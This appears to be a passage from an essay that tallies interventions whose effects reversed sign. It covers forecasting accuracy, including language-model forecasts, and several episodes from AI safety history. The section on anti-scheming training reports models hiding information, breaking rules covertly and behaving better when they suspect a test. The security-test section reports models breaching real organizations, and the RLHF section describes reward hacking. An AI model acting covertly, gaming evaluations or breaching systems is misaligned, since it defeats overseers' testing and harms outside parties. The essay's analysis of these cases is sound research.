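DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed a larger set of forecasts, from all 100 projects posted on an online prediction platform between 2020 and 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect. Expertise in a project's field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

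Whether overestimation causes sign errors depends on its form. A forecaster who doubles every effect never gets a sign wrong, but one who adds 0.05 SD to every effect will expect benefit from any program whose true harm is smaller than that. In the bell curve fitted earlier to 141 trials of education programs, 21 percent of programs lowered scores, but only 4 percent lowered them by more than 0.05 SD. A forecaster with this bias and no other error would therefore get the sign wrong for about 17 percent of programs, all of them harmful.

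In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked language models to predict the effects found in economics studies, nearly all of them randomized, from the studies' public plans. She used only results that first appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts covering 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for a benchmark that predicted the average effect from the other papers. The older models did slightly worse than Astra but also beat the benchmark.

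Some of Astra's error comes from chance in the trials, so its error in forecasting the true effects is probably smaller than 0.053 SD. Its forecasts may still be too imprecise to give the sign of a typical small effect, since the median effect in large education trials is about 0.03 SD. Vivalt also found relatively few negative results, so someone who always predicted a benefit would get most of the signs right. The models made few negative forecasts too. Her sample is therefore a good test of how well models predict the size of a benefit but a weak test of whether they can identify harmful programs.

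### The surrogate index

Researchers can also use a trial's early results to forecast its later ones statistically. In 2019, the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index, which combines several short-run outcomes into one prediction of a long-run outcome. The method requires data from a trial that has measured only short-run outcomes, and a second data set that records both the short-run outcomes and the long-run one for different people, who need not have taken part in any trial.

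A researcher uses the second data set to estimate how the long-run outcome varies with the short-run ones, then uses that relationship to predict the long-run outcome for each person in the trial. The forecast effect is the average prediction for the treated group minus the average for the control group. Suppose that, in the second data set, each extra point on a test at age 8 goes with $100 more in yearly earnings at age 28, and each extra day of absence from school goes with $20 less. If a program raises scores by 2 points and absence by 3 days, the forecast effect on earnings is $200 − $60 = $140 a year.

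The surrogate index method works if two assumptions hold. The program must affect the long-run outcome only through the short-run outcomes included in the index, and the link between short-run and long-run outcomes must be the same in both data sets. Boston's preschools probably violated the first assumption with respect to test scores. In Tennessee, an index made only from early scores would have forecast a gain when the later effect was a loss. A surrogate index can therefore get the sign wrong however large the trial is. Adding short-run outcomes can help only if they capture whatever causes the late effect.

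### How fast the forecasts get worse

In *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Bernard tested the surrogate index on eight trials of development programs, including the Kenyan deworming program, the Ugandan cash grants, conditional cash transfers in Colombia and Mexico, and psychotherapy for mothers in Pakistan. The trials had run for 5 to 20 years, so he could compare each forecast with the actual result.

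He measured accuracy by the average squared difference between forecast and result. This equals the square of the average error (the bias) plus the variance of the errors (the noise). The forecasts were too low by 0.047 SD on average, so he added 0.047 SD to each, which left only the noise.

Directly comparing short-range and long-range forecasts could mislead, because researchers may attempt long-range forecasts only for things that are easy to predict. Bernard therefore compared forecasts of the same result made from different amounts of data. For example, a researcher can predict the ten-year effect of deworming on income from the first two years of data, which is an eight-year forecast, or from the first six years, which is a four-year forecast. The question is equally hard in both cases, so any difference in accuracy comes from the horizon.

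The squared error grew by about 0.0009 for each year of horizon. If that rate continued for 100 years, the typical error would be about 0.3 SD. The true effects in the eight trials had a variance of 0.054, or a spread of about 0.23 SD.

Bernard then asked how far a forecast should change somebody's mind, using a model by Duncan Webb. The forecaster starts from the belief that the effect in any given year is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a typical size that doesn't change over time. She receives a forecast and combines it with that belief. The weight that she gives the forecast is

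weight = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of forecast noise).

If the noise is small, the weight is close to 1 and she believes the forecast. If the noise is large, she mostly keeps her starting belief that the effect is zero. With Bernard's estimates, the weight falls to 10 percent after 561 years and 1 percent after 6,168 years. A forecast that an intervention will do 100 units of good in the year 561 years from now should then lead her to expect 10 units. (A passage in the body of the report gives 1,600 and 18,000 years instead. Only the shorter times fit its published estimates, and the longer ones would require noise to grow about a third as fast.)

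### From weight to sign agreement

Sign agreement is the share of cases in which the forecast and the true effect point the same way. If both are normally distributed around zero, it depends only on their correlation, r. One way to see this is to picture a round cloud of random points. The horizontal position of each point is the forecast, and its position along a second, tilted axis is the true effect. If the angle between the axes is θ, the correlation is the cosine of θ. The two signs differ for a point only if it lies in one of two opposite wedges, each with angle θ. Because the cloud is round, the wedges contain 2θ out of every 2π points, a share of θ/π. The signs therefore agree in a share 1 − θ/π, which is the same as

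sign agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This is 50 percent with no correlation and 100 percent with a perfect one. A correlation of 0.5 gives two thirds, the figure used earlier for early and late estimates from the same children.

In Bernard's model, the correlation between the forecast and the true effect is the square root of the weight. With a weight of 10 percent, the correlation is 0.32, and the forecast and the true effect have the same sign about 60 percent of the time. With a weight of 1 percent, the correlation is 0.1, and the signs match about 53 percent of the time.

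| Horizon | Weight on the forecast | Correlation with the true effect | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 76% | 0.87 | 84% |
| 100 years | 38% | 0.62 | 71% |
| 561 years | 10% | 0.32 | 60% |
| 6,168 years | 1% | 0.10 | 53% |

The sign therefore gets closer to a coin flip but never quite becomes one. These percentages are for the effect in a single year, but someone evaluating an intervention usually wants the sign of the running total. If effects and forecast errors were independent from year to year, agreement on the total's sign would depend on the average weight over all the years up to that point, and would be about 67 percent over 561 years and 57 percent over 6,168. If the true effect were the same every year, the precise forecasts for the first few years would be nearly enough to determine the sign of the total. How much an effect persists therefore matters as much here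 as how fast forecasts get worse.

The same conversion gives a rough figure for Astra's forecasts of trial results. After adjusting for chance in the trials, Vivalt found that the forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for always predicting zero. That is about 62 percent lower, which implies a correlation of 0.79 and sign agreement of 79 percent if the formula's assumptions hold. But the signs here follow the wording of each question, so a fall in school absence counts as negative. A model can get many signs right just by knowing that attendance programs tend to reduce absence.

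### What a near-chance sign is worth

A forecast's value falls more slowly than its accuracy in predicting whether an effect is positive or negative. If a forecast is z of its own standard deviations above zero, the expected true effect is r × z times the standard deviation of true effects, where r is the correlation between forecasts and true effects. Someone who supports an intervention when the forecast is positive and opposes it when the forecast is negative therefore gains a share r of what perfect foresight would give. In Bernard's model that share is 32 percent after 561 years and 10 percent after 6,168 years, when the forecast gets the sign right only 53 percent of the time.

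The forecast does better than that figure suggests because its mistakes tend to be about small effects. After 561 years it has the right sign for 60 percent of all effects, but for about 75 percent of beneficial effects as large as 0.46 SD, twice the typical spread. If effects after 6,168 years were ten times as large as effects today, acting on the forecast would be worth as much per year as acting on a perfect forecast of today's effects. Whether such a small advantage should guide a decision also depends on what the action costs and what else the money could do.

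The link between signs and value depends on the bell curve, and Bernard warns that many real quantities have fatter tails. Suppose an intervention has a 99 percent chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 1 percent chance of doing 200 units of harm. A forecaster who predicts that it will help has a 99 percent chance of being right, even though its expected value is about −1.

### Where the 50 percent comes from

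Bernard could remove the bias in his forecasts only because he knew the actual results. Someone forecasting a new program doesn't know them, and the direction of the bias isn't obvious, since the surrogate index's forecasts were too low on average and those from people on the prediction platform were too high. If true effects follow Bernard's curve, a constant error of 0.047 SD would give the wrong sign in about 8 percent of cases even without noise. The share would be larger where true effects are smaller, as they are in large education trials.

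The results also depend on how much true effects vary between programs. The eight trials tested intensive programs such as cash grants and psychotherapy, whose effects had a spread of 0.23 SD, compared with only about 0.05 SD for the 141 education trials. If forecast noise grew as fast for the education trials, the weight on a forecast would fall to 10 percent after about 26 years instead of 561, and sign agreement would be close to 60 percent within a generation. The noise might also be smaller for programs with such small effects, but nobody has checked. The spread could also change over time. If the noise and the variance of true effects grew in proportion, the weight would never fall. If effects fade, as most measured benefits do, the weight falls faster. If the spread had halved by year 100, sign agreement in that year would be 62 percent instead of 71 percent.

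Noise grows by an estimated 0.0009 a year, but the standard error is 0.0011, so the eight trials are consistent with no decline in accuracy at longer horizons. Bernard tried several alternatives, and the table shows the sign agreement each one implies.

| How forecast noise grows | Years until agreement is 60% | Years until agreement is 53% |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 561 | 6,168 |
| Upper end of its plausible range | 158 | 1,735 |
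| Without allowing for how hard each question is | 187 | 2,047 |
| Upper end of that plausible range | 84 | 923 |
| Growth that speeds up | 68 | 337 |
| Growth that slows down | 13,276 | 484,318 |

Bernard chose the shapes in the last two rows rather than estimating them, because 20 years of data can't distinguish them from a straight line. The two rows are about 200 times apart at 60 percent agreement. All six rows also extrapolate far beyond what the trials measured. A 20-year follow-up of deworming records the income of the people who took the pills. After 561 years those people will have been dead for centuries, and any remaining effect will be on their descendants or on Kenya as a whole. There is no reason to expect errors about these two kinds of effect to grow at the same rate. The trials may also be unusually predictable, since they are among the few that researchers chose to follow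 up.

The assumption that matters most for a sign-error rate is that true effects average zero. Bernard defends it as a starting point for a randomly chosen intervention, citing the finding that most social programs don't work and the principle that, without evidence, good and bad effects are equally likely. As the horizon grows, the forecast gets less weight and the forecaster falls back on this starting belief, which gives each sign a 50 percent chance. A different starting belief would give a different limit. If the average true effect were positive and half as large as the standard deviation, 69 percent of effects would be positive, and someone who ignored all forecasts and always expected benefit would have a sign-error rate of 31 percent at any horizon.

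The average effect seems to be above zero over a few years. Most education trials found positive effects, and Hart and colleagues estimated that only about 1 in 40 children's programs would leave participants worse off as adults. Nobody has measured the average over centuries. It could be close to zero if benefits fade and hidden harms offset what remains, or clearly positive if, for example, healthier and richer societies go on to do better. The growth of forecast noise can show how soon a forecaster should fall back on the average, but not whether the average is positive or negative.

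## Episodes from the history of AI safety

For about 25 years, people working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have acted on forecasts that nobody could yet check. DiGiovanni counts some of their early efforts among the interventions that turned out to have the opposite effect from the one intended. Critics and defenders of each effort can usually name a harm or a benefit that followed it, and they mostly disagree about what would have happened without it.

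### Early warnings and the founding of AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a research institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. Within a few years he concluded that an AI more capable than people would probably be dangerous, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began working to prevent that danger. He wrote and lectured for two decades to persuade talented people to solve the safety problem before anyone built such an AI.

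Some of the people Yudkowsky reached founded AI companies. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) Altman said in the same message that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the British company DeepMind get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). According to Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The same source adds that one could read this as trolling, since Yudkowsky had said he cried at night after OpenAI's creation.

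Altman's remark is poor evidence of how much Yudkowsky sped anything up. Altman was needling a critic, and he had an interest in presenting his company as a result of that critic's work. But the links he listed are plausible. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. If Yudkowsky's warnings did help to start these companies, their main side effect was the opposite of what he wanted.

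OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit in 2015 partly for safety reasons, because they feared that Google would control AGI alone. In a 2023 text message to Elon Musk, another founder, Altman said he thought OpenAI had succeeded in ensuring that nobody was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI" (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026, from court records). Critics answer that a race between several companies leaves less time for safety work than a single cautious leader would. Former OpenAI employees joined the race in 2021 when they founded Anthropic, wanting a company more focused on safety. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that without the two companies' rivalry, the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly.

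Altman said he lost the most sleep over the idea that launching ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had already been "something really bad". The newsletter *AI #16* argues that founding OpenAI and the company's general path are more likely to have been such a mistake, unless the harm came from the excitement that ChatGPT caused.

How much difference the founding of OpenAI made depends on what the same researchers would have done elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, whom Musk has called the linchpin of OpenAI's success, was already working at Google and turned down a $6 million salary to leave, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He would presumably have kept building powerful systems there. On the other hand, although Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, OpenAI was the first to train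 transformers on ever larger amounts of text and sell the result to the public.

Even if people agreed on how much the warnings sped up AI, it would be unclear whether they did more good than harm, because they also created most of the field of AI safety. Suppose that losing a year of preparation raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that the researchers recruited by the warnings lower it by 3. The warnings then did net good if they brought advanced AI forward by less than 18 months. Nobody knows the true value of either percentage. The systems that Yudkowsky warned about may not exist yet, so the outcome that would show whether the warnings helped hasn't happened.

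### Training AI with human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano led early work on it at OpenAI as a safety project. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that he expected the simple version to run into trouble because people can't always judge the consequences of an AI's actions. But in 2017 most researchers thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers would move on to better ones, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems.

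The method worked better than expected and became a standard step in training commercial models. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly this way. Two months later the chatbot had 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate cited in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted his defense, argued there that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and an older model that had attracted far less attention. He guessed that ChatGPT's success led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of this was due to RLHF. If so, a safety project drew billions of dollars into the AI development its designers were worried about.

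Christiano replied that the chat format, the free access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become mattered more than the training method. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted this and pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which behaved erratically. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The comparison is useful if they were right, but Microsoft's chatbot also differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

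Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than they first appeared to. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano accepted that this was possible and estimated that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought these dollars did three to five times as much to speed up AGI as the average dollar. If the speed-up rises in proportion, the $10 billion might bring AGI forward by 3 to 10 weeks.

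To estimate the effect of the safety research, we multiply ChatGPT's effect by the share of ChatGPT's success that was due to RLHF, and then by the share of RLHF's contribution that other people would not have made anyway. The speed-ups in the table come from the debate, and the other two columns are illustrative.

| Speed-up from ChatGPT | Share due to RLHF | Share others would not have supplied | Speed-up from the research |
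|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 20% | 20% | about 7 hours |
| 4 weeks | 50% | 50% | 1 week |
| 10 weeks | 90% | 80% | about 7 weeks |

Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He didn't think losing a week would do major harm, because few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. He also expected most effective safety work to happen once systems were close to dangerous, and thought that holding back RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI and then invest faster when they realized their mistake.

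Christiano also argued that somebody was going to develop RLHF sooner or later. A commenter objected that the work must then have been neutral at best. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is most of what anyone achieves in science. He is right, but the argument applies to harms as well as benefits. If others would have produced RLHF two years later, both the harm and the benefit of doing it early last only two years. Replacement by others makes the net effect smaller, and it changes its sign only if they would have replaced the harm more fully than the benefit. That may have been the case here, because companies had a commercial reason to develop the method and less reason to study how it fails.

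Critics also object to what RLHF does to the models. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists insincere agreement with users and an incentive to produce whatever people find convincing, true or not. Christiano replied that without RLHF, people would have hidden the same faults with cruder fixes, and that RLHF makes realistic examples of deception easier to produce and study. He granted that if learning from human evaluation can't work, most of the benefits he claims aren't real.

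All these estimates come from people who had argued about RLHF for years, and Christiano was judging his own work. A speed-up of days or weeks seems more likely than one of years. Nobody has tried to estimate RLHF's benefit in the same units, so it is still unclear whether its net effect was good or bad.

### The OpenAI grant and the dismissal of its chief executive

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes the grant mainly as a way to gain influence over OpenAI's safety and governance work, which the foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, would oversee from the board with one other member. The foundation thought it fairly likely that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important if AI developed quickly, and it wanted that influence beforehand. It also disclosed that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei,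 both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

OpenAI became as important as forecast, which increases both the harm of any speed-up the grant caused and the value of any influence it secured. In the forum thread *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, one commenter called the grant probably the best the foundation had ever made. He would have accepted an AI race that ran 0.001 percent faster in exchange for an OpenAI 5 percent more focused on making AI safe, though he thought the real speed-up was much larger. Another thought a 0.1 percent speed-up would do more harm than the 5 percent did good, but said a decent argument could change his mind. Neither had a measurement of the speed-up or the change in focus, and they had no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

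The thread also contains an estimate that people with altruistic motives who went to work at OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. Most of them didn't join because of the grant. If it accounted for a twentieth of the effect by making OpenAI look respectable to such people, it would have brought advanced AI forward by 9 to 55 days. That is more than Christiano's guess for RLHF, and little of it would have come from the $30 million itself.

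In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky rejected the charge that the grant had been harmful. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He called OpenAI's overall effect highly debatable.

OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI seemed to vindicate the grant. A commenter in the thread replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had at the time, while the power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be about 0.06 percent of the 2027 amount. OpenAI later disbanded the team that was to use the promised computing power.

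By then the board had tried to use its power by firing Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Board members and executives testified about the firing in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had joined the board in 2021, described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News. Sutskever, who was also on the board, had spent about a year collecting evidence against Altman, which resulted in a 52-page document (Reuters, *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*). Mira Murati, then the head of technology, testified that Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Altman testified that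 there had been misunderstandings and that he had not tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and Sutskever changed sides because he feared the company would be destroyed. Altman returned, and directors Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also said the company dissolved two safety teams, including her own.

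The firing came closer to a reversal, by the directors' own standard, than any other episode here. They wanted more control over the chief executive and ended up with none. But they had little control to lose, because they couldn't dismiss the chief executive without losing most of the staff. If they had done nothing, they would have kept their seats, and perhaps continued to learn too late what the company was doing. The firing also led, through the lawsuit, to sworn testimony that the public would otherwise never have heard.

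Those five days could have ended differently. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman hadn't come back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. It is unclear whether a collapse would have been bad for safety, since most of the staff would have moved to Microsoft and continued their work. The remaining directors also discussed having Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership. If they had agreed, many of the people who now call the dismissal a blunder might call it a triumph. On November 18, one day after the firing, a commenter in the thread about the grant gave a substantial probability that it would prove a major blunder and a smaller but real probability that it would prove one of the best decisions ever made.

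OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the trial didn't settle any of this. It's also unclear how to count the episode. Karnofsky's board seat had given the foundation a part in OpenAI's governance, but Sutskever and McCauley didn't owe their seats to the grant. A researcher could treat the grant and the dismissal as two interventions with separate signs, or count the dismissal as a late effect of the grant.

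### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It wanted to bind itself and hoped its rivals and governments would copy the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had rewritten the policy to drop the pledge, and that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

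A promise that lapses is a case of fading. The pledge would be a sign error only if it left matters worse than if Anthropic had never made it, which could have happened. Legislators may have put off binding rules because companies seemed to be regulating themselves, and people may have taken jobs at Anthropic because they trusted the pledge. Its removal may also make other companies' future promises less believable. Each of these harms could outlast the benefit and leave a net loss.

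The case for the policy is that it gave Anthropic's staff a written standard to hold the company to for two and a half years, and that the frameworks it inspired survive in some form. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pledge ever changed a decision. Dropping it didn't end all restraint, since Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after security failures. We don't know whether legislators would have acted sooner if there had been no voluntary pledges. Without some evidence that they would have, the pledge belongs among the interventions whose benefits shrank toward zero.

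### Training models not to scheme

A model schemes if it secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published the results of training two models not to scheme. They measured how often the models acted covertly, such as by hiding information from the user or breaking a rule without admitting it. After the training, this rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other.

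The models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers showed that models behaved better when they believed they were being tested than when they did not, and wrote that they couldn't rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. In that case the training would have made the tests less informative, and developers might release a model that only looks safer.

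Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. A model that never acts covertly when it suspects a test, and does so 13 percent of the time otherwise, would have to suspect a test about 97 percent of the time for its overall rate to fall to 0.4 percent. OpenAI also reported that covert actions became rarer in cases where the model's reasoning treated the situation as real.

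The dispute is over how trained models compare with equally capable models that never had this training. Models have become better at recognizing tests as they have become more capable, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. To show that the training backfired, researchers would need evidence that trained models scheme more in real use than untrained ones do. Losing trust in the tests does real harm to researchers' ability to measure scheming, but the improvement in behavior could outweigh that harm.

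### Security tests that harmed outsiders

Developers test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks, so they can add safeguards before release. The tests should take place in isolation. In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. The same month, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another security evaluation.

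In these cases the tests did the kind of harm they were supposed to help prevent, and the victims had not agreed to take part. That isn't enough to make testing harmful on balance. Both companies stopped some of their work and strengthened their controls afterwards, and outside investigators published what they found. Without tests, developers would have released the same models knowing less about them, and the first breach might have come from a customer with worse intentions.

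The right comparison depends on which decision we are judging. The tests may well have done good compared with no testing, but compared with the same tests in properly isolated systems, they did harm and gained little beyond the knowledge that the isolation could fail. The second comparison is useful for designing next year's tests, but the first is the right one for counting sign errors. Because the harm came first and any benefit will come later, a tally made in August 2026 would have made the tests look their worst.

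### Work that seems to have kept its sign

Some efforts have attracted little dispute. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described practical ways in which AI systems could go wrong, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The paper was meant to interest ordinary machine learning researchers in the subject. Reward hacking has since become a standard research topic, and developers regularly find it in their most capable models.

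The early RLHF experiments also warned that models could learn to please their judges, and that warning has held up. Researchers asked people to judge from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to hold it.

Critics could argue that publications like these made AI companies look responsible, or that better ways to prevent reward hacking make models more profitable. Defenders could answer that a list of problems has a tiny commercial effect. Somebody else would probably have written a similar list within a few years, which reduces the benefit but gives no reason to think the overall effect was negative. These cases rarely appear in discussions of backfire because nobody is angry about them. A record compiled from disputes will therefore overcount reversals, as popular lists of failures do.

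### Were the risks unknown or misjudged?

A reader of DiGiovanni's essay asked for the clearest known case of a sign flip, where people had been confident of a benefit and then became confident of a harm. The reader didn't think early publicity about AI risk qualified, because most of the people involved had probably thought its effect could be good or bad.

DiGiovanni replied that this sets the bar too high. In his view, most early advocates considered their work beneficial in expectation and thought that no reasonable allowance for unknown considerations would change that verdict. If they later moved from an uncertain estimate centered on benefit to an uncertain one centered on harm, the original verdict was fragile, and present verdicts may be too. He granted that a flip between two confident verdicts would be stronger evidence. His best candidate for such a flip comes from animal welfare,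 where advocates who persuaded people to eat less beef later realized that many would eat more chicken instead, causing far more animals to suffer.

The reader answered that people had known about all of these risks but given them the wrong weight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the "attention hazard", the danger of drawing people's attention to a harmful possibility, in 2011. By 2015 people at conferences were saying that MIRI did net harm for this reason. The argument about small animals had appeared in 2007. The reader added that effective altruists used to expect to discover entirely new considerations, but have mostly refined old ones since about 2016. DiGiovanni responded that people had been only coarsely aware of the risks, and gave them too little weight because they couldn't picture the specific chain of events, such as a warning that inspires the founding of a company.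 He counts this as evidence for the pessimistic induction.

Whether people overlooked the danger or underestimated it doesn't affect the count, but it does affect what to do next. People who systematically give known dangers too little weight can correct for this by giving them more. If nobody has imagined the decisive danger, the only correction available is a general allowance for surprises, and its size and direction are hard to justify.

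A list of interventions that backfired is evidence of bad judgment only if more of them backfired than people expected. Suppose the people behind ten projects each thought there was a 40 percent chance of doing harm and went ahead because the expected benefit was positive. If four of the projects do harm, their estimates were accurate, even though 40 percent of the projects backfired. Few early advocates of AI safety wrote down a probability, and anyone who reconstructs one now may be biased by already knowing about ChatGPT.

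### What a count would need

These episodes are a poor basis for estimating a base rate. There are nine if the warnings, the founding of OpenAI, the grant and the dismissal each count separately. The 2016 paper appears to have worked in the intended direction, the pledge faded, and the other seven are unresolved. The share that backfired is therefore 0 percent if none of the seven did and 78 percent if all of them did. That range covers only these nine, which are included because people argue about them.

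We lack a list of safety efforts drawn up before their outcomes were known. It is also too early to judge the results. Most of the episodes are less than ten years old, and their supporters and critics care chiefly about whether the arrival of very powerful AI goes well, which isn't known yet.

Grant records could supply the list of interventions. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for many grants when it made them, so a researcher could take every grant on AI risk from 2017, including the forgotten ones. These would include the OpenAI grant and three smaller ones. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million to Yudkowsky's institute. *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes $1,995,425 for Bostrom's research group at Oxford, and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*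 (2017) describes $403,890 to support a university center. OpenAI received 83 percent of the money in these four grants. A rate per dollar would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the OpenAI grant helped or did harm, while a rate per grant would give it the same weight as the others. The study should report both.

The documents from 2017 would also protect the study from hindsight bias. The OpenAI page, for example, lists questions for later review: whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still among the leading AI groups, and how far its leaders and the foundation agreed about the risks. OpenAI is plainly still among the leading groups. The other two questions are harder to answer, and Altman's firing is relevant to both.

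Next, the researcher needs a comparison group. The best available might be applicants the foundation narrowly rejected that year, if it were willing to share their names. Their outcomes would give some idea of how the funded groups would have done without the money, but not of how a grant affected the rest of the field. There may also be no rejected applicant similar to OpenAI.

Several people who had no part in the grants would then score each one. They would write the strongest cases for benefit and for harm, then estimate the probability that the net effect so far was harmful. If 20 grants had an average probability of 20 percent, the best estimate would be four harmful grants, even if nobody could say which four. Grants on which the scorers differed widely would go in the unresolved column.

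The scores would not be independent, because most of them depend on how much harm comes from bringing advanced AI forward by a day. The scorers could deal with this by estimating each grant's safety benefit separately from how much it speeds up advanced AI. The three grants below are hypothetical.

| Grant | Safety benefit (units) | Speed-up (days) | Harmful if a day costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
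| Theoretical research | 1 | 0.1 | 10 units |
| New training method | 10 | 2 | 5 units |
| Stake in an AI company | 20 | 40 | 0.5 units |

One grant in three did harm if a day counts as a loss of 1 unit, and two in three did if it counts as a loss of 7. Changing this number can change whether several grants count as harmful at once, so 20 grants may contain much less information than 20 unrelated social programs. Reporting the rate for a range of values would at least show how much of the disagreement comes from that number.

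The 2017 grants will be ten years old in 2027 and twenty in 2037. One year's grants from one foundation would still give a wide range for the base rate, so the researcher would want to include several early years and other funders. She should also have new scorers repeat the scoring every few years, because if verdicts keep switching between helpful and harmful, the current ones deserve less trust. Even repeated scoring would miss any early effort that contributed to a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

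## Choosing a reference class

Nobody has counted sign errors in AI safety work, so anyone who wants a sign-error rate for it has to borrow one from other interventions. The past cases that supply the rate are the reference class. The borrowed rate may be 3 percent in one field and nearly 50 percent in another.

### One case, many classes

Suppose a patient is about to join a trial of a new cancer drug and wants to know how likely the drug is to beat the standard treatment. *Treatment Success in Cancer* (2013) reports that investigators favored the new treatment in 39 of 49 trials by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (80 percent), but in 37 of 84 trials by a publicly funded Canadian group (44 percent). If a company pays for the patient's trial and a public group runs it, the trial resembles both sets of trials. Her type of cancer and the type of drug put the trial in further classes, each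 with its own rate.

The probability of an event can change with how we classify it, a problem Hájek (2007) discusses in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. Philosophers usually raise this against the view that probabilities are frequencies, and many consider it fatal. Hájek argues that the rival views, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, have their own versions of the problem.

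The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but narrow classes often contain few cases. If five earlier projects did no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 45 percent. If 200 did no harm, the rate is probably below 1.5 percent, but 200 projects will seldom all resemble the new one closely.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. That might help a foundation with thousands of similar grants and known results, but AI safety has few cases and almost no agreed results.

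### Experiments on websites

Software companies test a change by showing it to a randomly chosen share of their users. The intended direction of the effect is clear, because teams build features they believe are useful. In Microsoft's early experiments, about a third of ideas significantly improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third made it significantly worse. Chance alone would make only about 2.5 percent of ideas look significantly worse, so most of these harms were real.

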